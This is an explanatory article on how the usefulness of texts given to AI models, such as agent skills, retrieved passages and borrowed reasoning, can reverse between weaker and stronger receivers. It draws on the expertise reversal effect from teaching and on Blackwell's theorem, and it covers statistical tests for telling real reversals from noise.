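# Do outputs that help weak AI models also help strong ones? Capability gaps and reversals in usefulness rankings

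## What does it mean for a usefulness ranking to reverse?

A usefulness ranking orders a set of texts by how much each one improves an AI model's performance when the model is given that text. The texts may be hints, explanations, retrieved documents or instruction files, written by people or by other models. The method is appealing because nobody has to judge whether an explanation is good, only count how many more problems the model solves with it than without it. But the count depends on the model. The order can change when a stronger or weaker model is used instead, and the text that helped the first model most may help the second one least, or harm its performance.

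Here, an *artefact* is a piece of text or code that somebody gives to a model to use. Its *producer* is the person or model that made it, and its *receiver* is the model that gets it. A model's *capability* is its score on the task without an artefact.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one such artefact, an *agent skill* for working with Excel spreadsheets. An agent skill is a bundle of written instructions and scripts that an AI agent (a model that works through a task by calling software tools) loads when a task needs it. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models with and without this skill on 200 spreadsheet requests drawn from online forums. The larger model, gpt-5.4, solved 59.0% of the requests without the skill and 67.5% with it, a gain of 17 requests. The smaller one, gpt-5.4-mini, fell from 48.0% to 39.5%, a loss of 17.

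Lan and colleagues attribute this to steps the file leaves unstated, such as inspecting the workbook before an edit and checking it afterwards, which the stronger model takes anyway and the weaker one skips. gpt-5.4-mini does not seem to have simply ignored the file. They also measured how far its sequence of steps lay from gpt-5.4's, on a scale where 0 means the same procedure, and the file cut that distance from 0.227 to 0.111 even though the smaller model solved fewer tasks.

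### Measuring the gain

The *usefulness gain* of an artefact A for a receiver R is a subtraction:

gain(R, A) = score(R with A) − score(R with nothing)

Both scores have to come from the same tasks, because otherwise a difference in task difficulty would be mistaken for a gain. For the spreadsheet file, the gain is +8.5 percentage points with gpt-5.4 as the receiver and −8.5 with gpt-5.4-mini.

When two artefacts compete for the same receiver, the score with nothing drops out:

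gain(R, A) − gain(R, B) = score(R with A) − score(R with B)

Ranking artefacts against each other does not require a run without an artefact. That run only shows which artefacts are worse than giving the receiver nothing. It is easy to skip, but a researcher who skips it can rank the artefacts correctly without noticing that they all do harm.

### What can change when the receiver changes

Suppose there are two artefacts for some programming task. One is a beginner's checklist. The other is a short note about a rare failure. A weak and a strong receiver try the same tasks with each, and the (invented) results are these:

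| Receiver | Nothing | Checklist | Note on the rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 60% (+20) | 45% (+5) |
| Strong | 85% | 84% (−1) | 91% (+6) |

The numbers are plausible. The checklist lists steps that the strong receiver already takes without being told, so it helps that receiver little. The weak receiver rarely gets far enough for the rare failure to matter, but that failure accounts for a good part of the strong receiver's remaining errors.

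The weak receiver does better with the checklist, but the strong receiver does better with the note. This is a *ranking reversal*. Someone who tested both artefacts only on the weak receiver would choose the checklist, and the strong receiver would then score 84% instead of the 91% it gets with the note. Testing only on the strong receiver and then giving the note to the weak one would lower the weak receiver's score by 15 points.

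The checklist has also changed sign, since it helps the weak receiver and slightly harms the strong one. A *sign change* is a swap in which one of the two artefacts is an empty file. An empty file has a gain of exactly zero for every receiver, so it can be ranked with the other artefacts. The weak receiver's order is then checklist, note, empty file, and the strong receiver's order is note, empty file, checklist.

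Either event can happen without the other. If the checklist had raised the strong receiver to 87%, both artefacts would help both receivers, but the order would still flip because the note's gain of 6 points would exceed the checklist's 2. If the checklist had stayed at 84% and the note had lowered the strong receiver to 82%, both artefacts' effects would have changed sign, but the checklist would still rank above the note.

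In the mildest case, the gains differ in size between receivers but keep their order. Had the checklist taken the strong receiver to 93%, its gain would have been 8 points, down from 20 for the weak receiver. It would still have beaten the note's 6, and a choice based on the weak receiver would have been correct. Differences of this kind are common but hard to interpret, because they depend on the scale. In percentage points, the note is worth about the same to both receivers, +5 and +6, but it removes one in twelve of the weak receiver's remaining failures and two in five of the strong receiver's. A receiver that already solves nearly everything has little room to gain, whatever the artefact. A swap in order or a change of sign, by contrast, holds under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher.

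How much a reversal matters also depends on where in the order it occurs. Lan and colleagues had gpt-5.4 revise the Anthropic file to suit gpt-5.4-mini, mostly by making the unstated steps explicit. With the revised file, gpt-5.4-mini reached 51.5% and gpt-5.4 reached 81.3%. The revised file ranked first for both models, but the original ranked second for gpt-5.4 and last for gpt-5.4-mini, which did better with no file. Anyone who only wanted the best of the three options would have picked the revised file after testing on either model.

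### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

In writing about these results, "the capability gap" can mean either of two quantities. The *producer-receiver gap* is the producer's capability minus the receiver's. The *gap between receivers* is the difference in capability between two models that receive the same artefact.

Lan and colleagues' spreadsheet result concerns the gap between two receivers. Without the file, gpt-5.4 scored 59.0% and gpt-5.4-mini scored 48.0%, a difference of 11 points. The gap between producer and receiver is unknown for the original file, because there is no benchmark score for whoever at Anthropic wrote it. For the version gpt-5.4 revised, that gap is 11 points when gpt-5.4-mini receives it and zero when gpt-5.4 does.

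*Beyond In-Context Learning* (2025) presents LongGuide, a method in which a model writes guidelines for a task from examples. Guidelines written by Mistral, the weaker model, raised ChatGPT's score on English-to-Japanese translation from 36.1 to 39.7, on a measure of overlap with a reference text. They also raised its score on news summaries from 20.1 to 21.4, but lowered it from 14.5 to 14.0 when the prompt also included worked examples. So a model can gain from a weaker model's output, even though the producer-receiver gap is negative. The paper adds that some guidelines from a stronger model may not help a weaker one, because the weaker model may misinterpret them.

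The reason given for that last claim would hold even without a capability gap between producer and receiver, although the claim sounds as if it is about that gap. A model that misreads guidelines might misread them no matter who wrote them.

Any experiment with a single producer has this ambiguity. If the producer of the toy checklist scores 90% on the task, the producer-receiver gap is 50 points for the weak receiver and 5 for the strong one. These gaps differ by 45 points, which is also the difference between the receivers' own scores. Any difference in the checklist's usefulness could therefore be explained equally well by the receiver being weak or by the receiver being far below the producer. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the producer too, and test whether the weak receiver fares differently with a checklist from a producer nearer its own level.

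*SkillGen* (2026) does vary both. It gave skills generated by each of several models to the other models, for 120 combinations across four benchmarks, and compared each receiver's score with its own score without a skill. The gain was zero or better in 70% of the combinations and exceeded five points in 42%. (Some gains were zero by construction, because skills that the generating pipeline had rejected counted as empty files.) The strongest models were not reliably the best producers. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the most useful skills on average came from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science exercises, they came from GPT-5.4-Nano. These results are evidence against the idea that stronger models write more useful skills, but because they are averaged over receivers, they don't show whether any two skills swap places between a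 weak receiver and a strong one.

### The precedent in teaching

Educational psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since the 1990s. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) is named after the finding that teaching techniques that work very well for beginners can stop helping experienced learners, and can even set them back.

The early evidence came from technical training. In 1998 Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams and followed them from novice level through several rounds of intensive practice. At the start, the trainees learned best from diagrams with explanatory text embedded in them. By the end, they did better with the diagram alone. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, Kalyuga (2007) reports the advantage of embedded text on a fault-finding test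 as an effect size of 1.89 for novices and −0.88 after training. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within a group.

A later experiment by Kalyuga and Sweller, published in 2004, has a design that is easy to adapt to models. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) reports that 42 Year 9 pupils at a girls' school in Sydney took a pre-test in coordinate geometry, and the experimenters split them at the median into a weaker and a stronger half. Within each half, they randomly assigned pupils to one of two lessons. Some pupils solved eight problems unaided, while the others got the same eight problems with full solutions to every second one. On a post-test, pupils in the weaker half did significantly better if they had received worked solutions. In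 the stronger half, there was no significant difference between the two lessons.

Kalyuga's review gives the effect sizes as 1.20 for the weaker half and −0.36 for the stronger. The experiment established an interaction, meaning that the worked solutions were significantly more useful to the weaker pupils than to the stronger ones. The negative effect size is weak evidence of a reversal, because the stronger half had only 21 pupils and the standard error is roughly 0.4. The results are compatible with either a reversal or an advantage that shrinks to zero. Kalyuga distinguishes these two outcomes in the review and reserves "actual reversal" for cases where the sign flips.

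Better evidence comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers, learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (an effect size of 0.505), and learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less (0.428). On average, then, the ranking reverses. Both effects are medium-sized, much smaller than the novice effects in the early experiments, and the pattern is weaker in languages and the humanities.

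Individual studies do not all follow the average pattern. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* found that the advantage of worked examples shrank as prior knowledge rose, but its results left unclear whether the advantage ever became a disadvantage. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* found the opposite pattern. Lessons in how to combine text with pictures improved recall only for learners who already knew enough about the subject, and did not help the rest, or even hindered them. Kalyuga's review describes a study by Seufert with three levels of prior knowledge, in which the lowest group could not use the help at all, the middle group gained a lot from it, and the top group did no better with it than without. If that is typical, usefulness may rise and then fall as the receiver gets stronger, and whether a study finds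 a reversal, and in which direction, will depend on which two levels it compares.

### What carries over to models

The same logic applies here, with an artefact in place of a lesson and a receiver in place of a learner. A reversal is still the point where two lines cross. The practice of measuring capability beforehand, on the same task, is also worth copying.

Pupils study the material, put it away and then sit a test, so the experiments measure what they learned. A model, by contrast, usually has the artefact in its input while it works, and its weights don't change. Poor retention can explain why a lesson didn't help a pupil, but not why an artefact in the input didn't help a model.

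The explanation travels worst. Psychologists mostly account for the effect with cognitive load theory, which starts from the small capacity of human working memory. A novice needs guidance because searching for a solution unaided would use that capacity up. An expert who gets the same guidance has to reconcile it with what they already know, and the reconciling uses up capacity as well. Several authors have looked for the counterpart of this load in language models, and they have not found the same thing:

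- Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, ties load to irrelevant material in the input and to interference left over from earlier tasks, and warns against equating human and machine cognition directly.
- *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) asks whether selective attention within a finite context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) amounts to a working memory.
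- *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) likens the context window to a working memory "without a capacity ceiling", which would leave nothing to overload.
- *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) treats load as a property of the prompt.

The last of these treats load as a property of the prompt alone, which makes it the same for every receiver, so it could not explain why one receiver gains where another loses. Kalyuga insists that for people, load exists only relative to what a particular learner knows, and that material essential for a novice can be a burden for an expert. A definition for models would also need to make load depend on the receiver. Adapala's experiment compares models, but the two smallest scored zero even on clean prompts, so it cannot show whether extra load hurts weak receivers more than strong ones.

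He-Yueya and colleagues reproduced the classroom pattern with a language model. They asked GPT-3.5 to predict the test scores of 120 invented pupils, and it predicted that worked examples would help the weaker pupils and make no difference to the stronger ones. But these predictions are about pupils, and the model's training data probably included descriptions of the original studies. The predictions are not evidence about what happens when GPT-3.5 itself is given worked examples.

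Anthropic's spreadsheet file also doesn't fit the classroom theory of expertise reversal, under which detailed guidance should help weak learners and hinder strong ones. The file helped the stronger gpt-5.4 and harmed the weaker gpt-5.4-mini. But Lan and colleagues also tried it on gpt-4.1-mini, by far the weakest of the three models, and that model gained the most, going from 15.5% solved without the file to 25.5% with it.

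## Do the same artefacts rank differently for weak and strong receivers?

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when everyone must agree about which of two sources of information is better. His theorem describes ideal decision-makers, so it shows which reversals are possible between perfectly rational receivers but does not predict what language models do.

The setting is a choice under uncertainty. For example, one of three modules in a program has a bug, and a programmer has to decide which to rewrite. A *signal* is a message whose content depends on the truth, possibly with some randomness. An ideal decision-maker starts with a probability for each possibility, updates them correctly after seeing the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

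One signal is a *garbling* of another if somebody who saw only the original could produce it, for instance by deleting parts or replacing some of them at random. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the condition in this form:

P(b | s) = Σₐ κ(a, b) · P(a | s)

Here s is the truth, a is a message from the original signal, b is a message from the garbled one, and κ(a, b) is the probability of turning a into b. Because κ does not depend on s, garbling can lose information about s but cannot add any.

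Blackwell proved that if signal B is a garbling of signal A, every ideal decision-maker expects to do at least as well with A as with B, whatever the starting probabilities and payoffs (*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse, that if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better for some decision and some starting probabilities. So when neither signal is a garbling of the other, A is better for some decisions and B for others.

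Suppose one hint reveals whether a bug is in the parser, another reveals whether it is in the database code, and neither hint can be derived from the other. A programmer who already knows that the parser works learns nothing from the first hint but can locate the bug with the second. The reverse is true for a programmer who already knows that the database code works. Both are rational, but they rank the hints in opposite orders because they know different things.

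Similarly, neither the checklist nor the note on a rare failure in the earlier toy example contains the other, so two receivers can rank them in opposite orders without either receiver being flawed. Ideal receivers could not, however, rank a full text and its abridgement in opposite orders, or a text and an empty file. An empty file is a garbling of every text, since anyone can produce one by discarding the text. An ideal receiver's expected gain from a text is therefore never negative, so a text cannot be helpful on average to one ideal receiver and harmful to another. If the spreadsheet skill really lowered gpt-5.4-mini's score, that model fell short of the ideal. One possible reason is that a model usually has to estimate how reliable a signal is, while an ideal receiver already has that information.

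### Receivers with limited abilities

Blackwell's decision-makers can also extract everything a message contains, however hard that is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, dropped this assumption. They describe a receiver by the set V of prediction rules available to it, and define the usable information that a message X carries about an unknown Y as

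I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error that any rule in V achieves without the message, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it achieves with the message. (The error measure is the logarithmic loss, which is large when a rule gave low probability to what turned out to be true.)

Their main example is an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message and the plain text contain the same information in the classical sense. But the encrypted message is almost useless to a receiver that cannot break the code. Processing a message can therefore create usable information, which is impossible for Blackwell's decision-makers.

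This means that rankings can reverse even between a text and a garbling of it. For example, a short plain-text hint taken from an encrypted solution is a garbling of that solution, so an ideal receiver would never do better with the hint. A limited receiver does better with the solution if it can decrypt it, and with the hint if it can't. Similarly, a strong model may do better with a terse technical note, and a weak model with a simplified version of it.

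Usable information can't be negative. Xu and colleagues derive this by assuming *optional ignorance*, which means the receiver can ignore a message and still make any prediction it could have made by using it. They note that many machine-learning models satisfy this assumption, often by setting some weights to zero so that an input has no effect.

A language model has no option to ignore a text in its prompt, because its weights are fixed. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) used the measure to study how online product listings influence AI agents, and they attribute optional ignorance only to networks "without frozen parameters". They add that a single message can have negative value even when optional ignorance holds, meaning the model would have predicted better without the message. With a fixed model, the average over many tasks can be negative too.

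### One skill library at three lengths

*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this, because it kept the advice the same and varied only how fully the text spelled it out. It used an existing library of skills for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, as the "moderate" version, then rewrote it into a concise and a detailed version with the same underlying principles. For heating food, for example, the concise version has one line: open the microwave, put the object in, heat it. The detailed version has six numbered steps with the exact commands, followed by two common mistakes.

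They gave each version to four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). They also repeated the experiment with three of Google's Gemma 3 models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved:

| Receiver | No skill | Concise | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
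| Qwen3 8B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 |

Yu and colleagues do not state the number of episodes, but the percentages imply 140 per run, so one episode is worth about 0.7 percentage points. For Qwen3, the concise and detailed results seem to come from a slightly different mix of household tasks than the other two columns. Reweighting them to the same mix does not change the order for any model.

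The three smallest models did worse with the detailed version of the skill than with the concise version or no skill. An ideal receiver would do at least as well with the detailed version, since it contains almost everything in the concise one. Gemma 3 4B solved 15 of 140 tasks with no skill and none with the detailed version. The detailed version lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 15.0 points but raised Qwen3 14B's by 9.6.

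The four options rank in exactly opposite orders for Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. The 8B model scored highest with no skill and lowest with the detailed version, and the reverse was true for the 32B model. Part of that symmetry is probably luck, since the 32B model's three scores with a skill lie within 2.2 points of each other, or about three episodes. Qwen3 4B scored higher with the moderate version than with no skill, but that difference also rests on only four episodes.

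The best level of detail does not change steadily with model size. As the Qwen3 models get larger, it goes from moderate to none to detailed, then stays at detailed. In the Gemma family, it is concise for the two smaller models and detailed for the largest. It also differs between the two 4B models, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that parameter count alone cannot determine it.

The gain from the detailed version alone shows a clearer pattern. It was negative for all three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and positive for all four with 12 billion or more. Capability, measured as the score with no skill, does not separate the models this way. Gemma 3 12B was the weakest of the seven on these tasks and gained 7.1 points, while Qwen3 8B was the third strongest and lost the most. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that a larger model can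 be weak at a task and still benefit from long instructions.

Yu and colleagues inspected Qwen3 8B's runs to see why it did best without any of these skills. They found that, unaided, it often followed short chains of actions that solved the task directly. The skills replaced these with longer procedures, and the model explored too much or deliberated unnecessarily. These particular skills were the problem, because the same model did far better with skills adapted to it. The paper's method, MASA, has a stronger model repeatedly rewrite the skill library in response to the receiver's failures. With the resulting library, Qwen3 8B solved 57.9% of the tasks, compared with 32.1% unaided.

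The effect also varied by kind of task. With the detailed version, Qwen3 8B fell from 54.3% to 6.5% on tasks that involve fetching one object and putting it somewhere. On heating tasks it rose from 6.2% to 21.9%, though each run had only 16 of them. On a benchmark with more heating tasks and fewer fetching tasks, the same model could have scored higher with the detailed version than with no skill.

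The study's other two environments show that the effect depends on the task. In a simulated online shop, a shared skill library slightly lowered the success rates of the 4B and 14B models and slightly raised those of the 8B and 32B models. On questions answered with web search, a shared library raised the average score of all four models by 0.6 to 4.8 points, so testing only on that task would not have revealed a sign change.

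### Passages that help one model and not another

In question answering, a common artefact is a retrieved passage, which is relevant text that a search system finds and adds to the model's input. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked whether the same passages are useful to every model. They measured each passage's usefulness gain for each model on each question. Answers are either right or wrong, so a passage counts as useful only when the model fails without it and succeeds with it. The receivers were Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

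On two of the three question sets, the passages useful to each model included, on average, only about half of those that human annotators marked as evidence. Useful passages overlapped more between models from the same family than between models from different families. The passages useful to a model also tended to be more predictable to it as text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some passages contain the right evidence in a form that a given model can't easily use.

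Zhang and colleagues then gave each model the passages that were useful to another. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Qwen3 8B answered 24.7% correctly with no passage and 74.6% with its own useful passages. It reached 60.6% with Qwen3 14B's useful passages, 58.1% with Qwen3 32B's and 55.0% with Llama's. Human-annotated passages gave 67.3%, more than any other model's passages did. They conclude that useful passages do not transfer between models.

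Part of that loss follows from the definition. If a model can already answer a question, no passage can improve its result, so its set of useful passages for that question is empty. A weaker model that borrows the set then gets nothing, even if a passage that would have helped it was available. The scores fit this explanation. Llama answered the most Natural Questions correctly without passages (36.2%), followed by Qwen3 32B, 14B and 8B. Among Llama and the two smaller Qwen3 models, the borrowed sets ranked in the reverse order, with Qwen3 8B's helping most and Llama's least.

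Apart from each model's advantage with its own set, these receivers largely agreed about whose passages were better. The experiment shows that a collection chosen by testing on a knowledgeable model will leave out passages that a less knowledgeable one needs. It is weaker evidence that two specific passages swap places in the ranking, because a passage that is useful to one model and redundant for another helps the first without making the second worse.

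Agreement was even higher when the models chose passages by judgement instead of by trial. Zhang and colleagues showed each model the top 20 search results and asked it to select the useful ones. On 2WikiQA, whose questions often require facts from several documents, Llama scored 36.4% with its own selection and 41.3% with Qwen3 32B's. Qwen3 32B scored 46.7% with its own and 43.0% with Llama's. So both the weaker and the stronger receiver did better with the stronger model's selection. On Natural Questions, changing the selector made a difference of only about a point.

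### Borrowed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can serve as an artefact for another model. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) inserts one model's reasoning about a problem where a second model would normally write its own, so the second model only has to give an answer. For comparison, it also leaves that space empty.

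They did this with five open models and 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. Each column below is a receiver, each row is a source of reasoning, and the entries are percentages of correct answers:

| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | gpt-oss 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
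| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ 32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO 32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

OpenThinker's reasoning produced the clearest reversal between weaker and stronger receivers. Compared with no reasoning, it raised Nemotron's score by 11 points and OpenThinker's own by 6, but lowered the scores of the three stronger receivers by 10 to 19 points. gpt-oss scored highest with no reasoning, although its own reasoning lowered its score by only two problems.

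Some rankings also reversed between receivers. Nemotron, the weakest receiver, did better with QwQ's reasoning than with gpt-oss's, 34% to 26%, while OpenThinker did better with gpt-oss's, 44% to 37%. But for all five receivers, reasoning from any of the three strong models was more useful than reasoning from either of the two weak ones.

Pal and colleagues were mainly interested in *consistency*, the rate at which different models give the same answer. On the medical problems, it rose from 25% to as much as 66% when models received the same reasoning. This included agreement on wrong answers, so higher consistency does not mean the reasoning was useful. Bad reasoning can lead all the receivers to the same mistake.

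Borrowed reasoning also often includes the answer, so a receiver can score well by copying it. The gain then reflects only whether the source got the problem right. To guard against this, Pal and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, delete every sentence that stated the answer and leave the rest unchanged. The table above uses these edited versions.

With QwQ's unedited reasoning, by contrast, all five receivers scored 40% or 41%, close to QwQ's own result, as one would expect if they were mostly copying. Nemotron benefited most from the leaked answers, gaining 13 more points from gpt-oss's unedited reasoning than from the edited version, and 7 more each from QwQ's and DAPO's. This moved gpt-oss from third to second place among Nemotron's sources. With a weak receiver, a text is therefore especially likely to seem useful because it contains the answer. The editing may not remove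 this effect completely, because a calculation that stops one step short of the result can still reveal it.

### How often does the order change?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared six kinds of explanation and found that they ranked in the same order of usefulness for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model saw an explanation of Llama 3 8B's answer to one question and predicted Llama's answer to a related one, across 1,204 pairs of questions. Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful for both, raising exact matches by 24.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 17.9 for DeepSeek-R1.

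GPT-5-mini gained 16.9 points when the explanation quoted the sentence that had most influenced Llama's answer, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 3.9. For DeepSeek-R1, this kind of explanation practically tied with the next best. Neither predictor is obviously weak, so this is a limited test of the effect of a capability gap. When Hong and Roth instead trained smaller models on the explanations, the results matched the predictors' well for step-by-step reasoning but poorly for several other kinds of explanation.

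We can count reversals from the published scores for the skill and reasoning experiments. A reversal occurs when two receivers rank the same two texts in opposite orders. Among the three versions of the ALFWorld library, with receivers compared only within their own family, the order reversed in 15 of 27 cases, about as often as it would if the rankings were unrelated. In the medical experiment, it reversed in only 16 of 100 cases.

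The difference comes from how far apart the texts were in quality. In 60 of the 100 medical cases, one text came from a strong model and the other from a weak one, and none of these rankings reversed. In the other 40, both texts came from strong models or both came from weak ones. Of these, 16 reversed, 16 did not, and 8 involved a tie, so receivers were no more likely than chance to agree when the texts were close in quality.

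These experiments cover a small range of models and tasks. None of the receivers in the skill, passage and reasoning experiments has more than 32 billion parameters, so the experiments compare small open models with medium-sized ones and don't show how a frontier model would rank the same texts. The tasks are text-based household chores, online shopping, short factual questions and clinical arithmetic. In the skill experiment, the Qwen3 models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have affected how well they handled long instructions. The reversal counts also give small and large differences equal weight. If two texts were equally useful to every receiver, random variation in the scores would reverse about half of the comparisons, which is roughly the rate in the ALFWorld experiment and among the closely matched medical sources.

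## How can a real reversal be told from noise?

Two receivers' scores can rank two artefacts in opposite orders even when the same artefact is better for both, because every score has some random error. A benchmark contains a limited sample of tasks, and a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time.

Suppose each receiver attempts 200 tasks with artefact A and a different 200 with artefact B, and solves about half of them. The standard error of each score, meaning the typical size of its random error, is

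√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, or 5 points. Now let A be truly 3 points better than B for both receivers. That lead is only 0.6 standard errors, so each receiver has a 27% chance of scoring higher with B. The receivers disagree whenever exactly one of them gets the order wrong, and the probability of that is

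2 × 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.40

An experimenter would see a reversal 40% of the time even though none exists. For that rate to fall to 5% with the same number of tasks, A would have to be almost 10 points better for both receivers.

Sign changes have the same problem. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed 8,769 runs from SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without skills written by people. Each agent attempted each task at most three times per condition. The average score was lower with the skill on 13 of the 83 tasks, but none of these losses was statistically significant, whereas 30 of the gains were.

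Looking at each agent and task separately, Zhang and Long found losses in 206 of 1,531 combinations. They then shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" within each combination, which removes any real effect, and the shuffled data had 368 losses on average. (That figure is somewhat too high as a yardstick, because shuffling a combination where the skill clearly helped often creates a loss.)

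Some of the harm from skills was real, though. Zhang and Long selected the combinations that showed a loss in some of the runs, then measured the same combinations in runs they had set aside. The average loss shrank from 55.6 points to 6.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 12.9. Three runs per condition are still too few to show which tasks skills harm, unless the true loss on a task exceeds roughly 24 to 30 points.

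### Reducing the noise

The cheapest remedy is to run the same tasks in every condition and compare the results task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the reason in terms of variance, the square of the standard error:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is positive when tasks that are easy with A also tend to be easy with B, which is usually true. Suppose a receiver solves 23 of 200 tasks only with A and 17 only with B, and gets the same result with both on the other 160. A leads by 3 points, as before, but the standard error is now about √40 / 200, or 3.2 points instead of 5. If A's true lead is 3 points for both receivers, the chance of a false reversal falls from 40% to about 28%.

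Averaging over repeated runs also reduces error, but only the part that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls *prediction noise*, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. It doesn't reduce *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a difference between two models at about 6 points for unpaired single runs, 4 points for paired ones, and 1 to 2 points for paired comparisons averaged over many runs. In a similar example from Miller with 198 questions, the smallest difference with an 80% chance of being detected falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is answered ten times instead of once.

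Prediction noise is large for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve agent configurations ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Within each configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some variation remained even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was set to zero.

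Rerunning a benchmark cannot reveal data noise, however. Wang gives the example of two models that each repeat the same answers on every run, one getting 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would never change their scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

Five runs on one task provide less evidence than one run on each of five tasks. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) has 1,800 runs but only 30 tasks, so its analysis first averages the five runs of each task. The smallest differences the analysis could reliably detect ranged from 8.3 to 16.0 points.

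Some studies use much finer margins. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of skills in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, averaging each gain over three runs and dropping pairs less than half a point apart. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), where most measurements covered only a handful of test cases, repeated measurements of a skill's gain had a median standard deviation of 3.2 points.

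### Testing for a change of direction

To find out whether two receivers respond differently to A and B, an experimenter can calculate a difference of differences:

D = (S_A − S_B) − (W_A − W_B)

S_A is the strong receiver's score with A, W_A is the weak receiver's, and so on. A *bootstrap* gives D a margin of error. The experimenter draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates D, repeating the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these D values form the interval. Each draw has to keep all four results for a task together. If several tasks share a document or a codebase, they have to be drawn as a group, since Miller found that ignoring such groups can make standard errors three times too small.

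*Group of Skills* (2026) applies a bootstrap of this kind to 87 tasks to compare two methods of picking skills from a library for one receiver. One method led by 3.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +10.4. D combines two such differences, so its interval would be about 1.4 times as wide if their errors were similar and independent.

An interval that excludes zero still does not establish a reversal. If A leads by 20 points for the weak receiver and by 2 for the strong one, D is −18, but A is the better choice for both. Gail and Simon published a test for actual changes of direction in 1985. They designed it for medical trials, where a treatment might help one group of patients and harm another. It translates directly to receivers:

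1. For each receiver, divide the difference between A and B by its standard error. The result is a z-score.
2. Square the z-scores. Add them up separately for the receivers that did better with A and for those that did better with B.
3. Compare the smaller sum with a cutoff that depends on the number of receivers.

SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, describes a version of the test for success rates. With two receivers, a reversal is significant at the 5% level if each receiver has a higher success rate with a different artefact, by at least 1.645 standard errors. The test's cutoff is the square of that number, 2.71.

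The following values are for four of the reversals described earlier, using the unpaired formula and counting one run per task. Each difference is the first option minus the second, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Weaker receiver | Stronger receiver | Smaller z² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel skill or nothing | gpt-5.4-mini: −8.5 (z = −1.72) | gpt-5.4: +8.5 (z = 1.77) | 2.96 |
| OpenThinker's reasoning or none | Nemotron 1.5B: +11 (z = 2.17) | gpt-oss 20B: −19 (z = −2.86) | 4.73 |
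| Detailed household skill or nothing | Qwen3 8B: −15.0 (z = −2.96) | Qwen3 14B: +9.6 (z = 1.63) | 2.66 |
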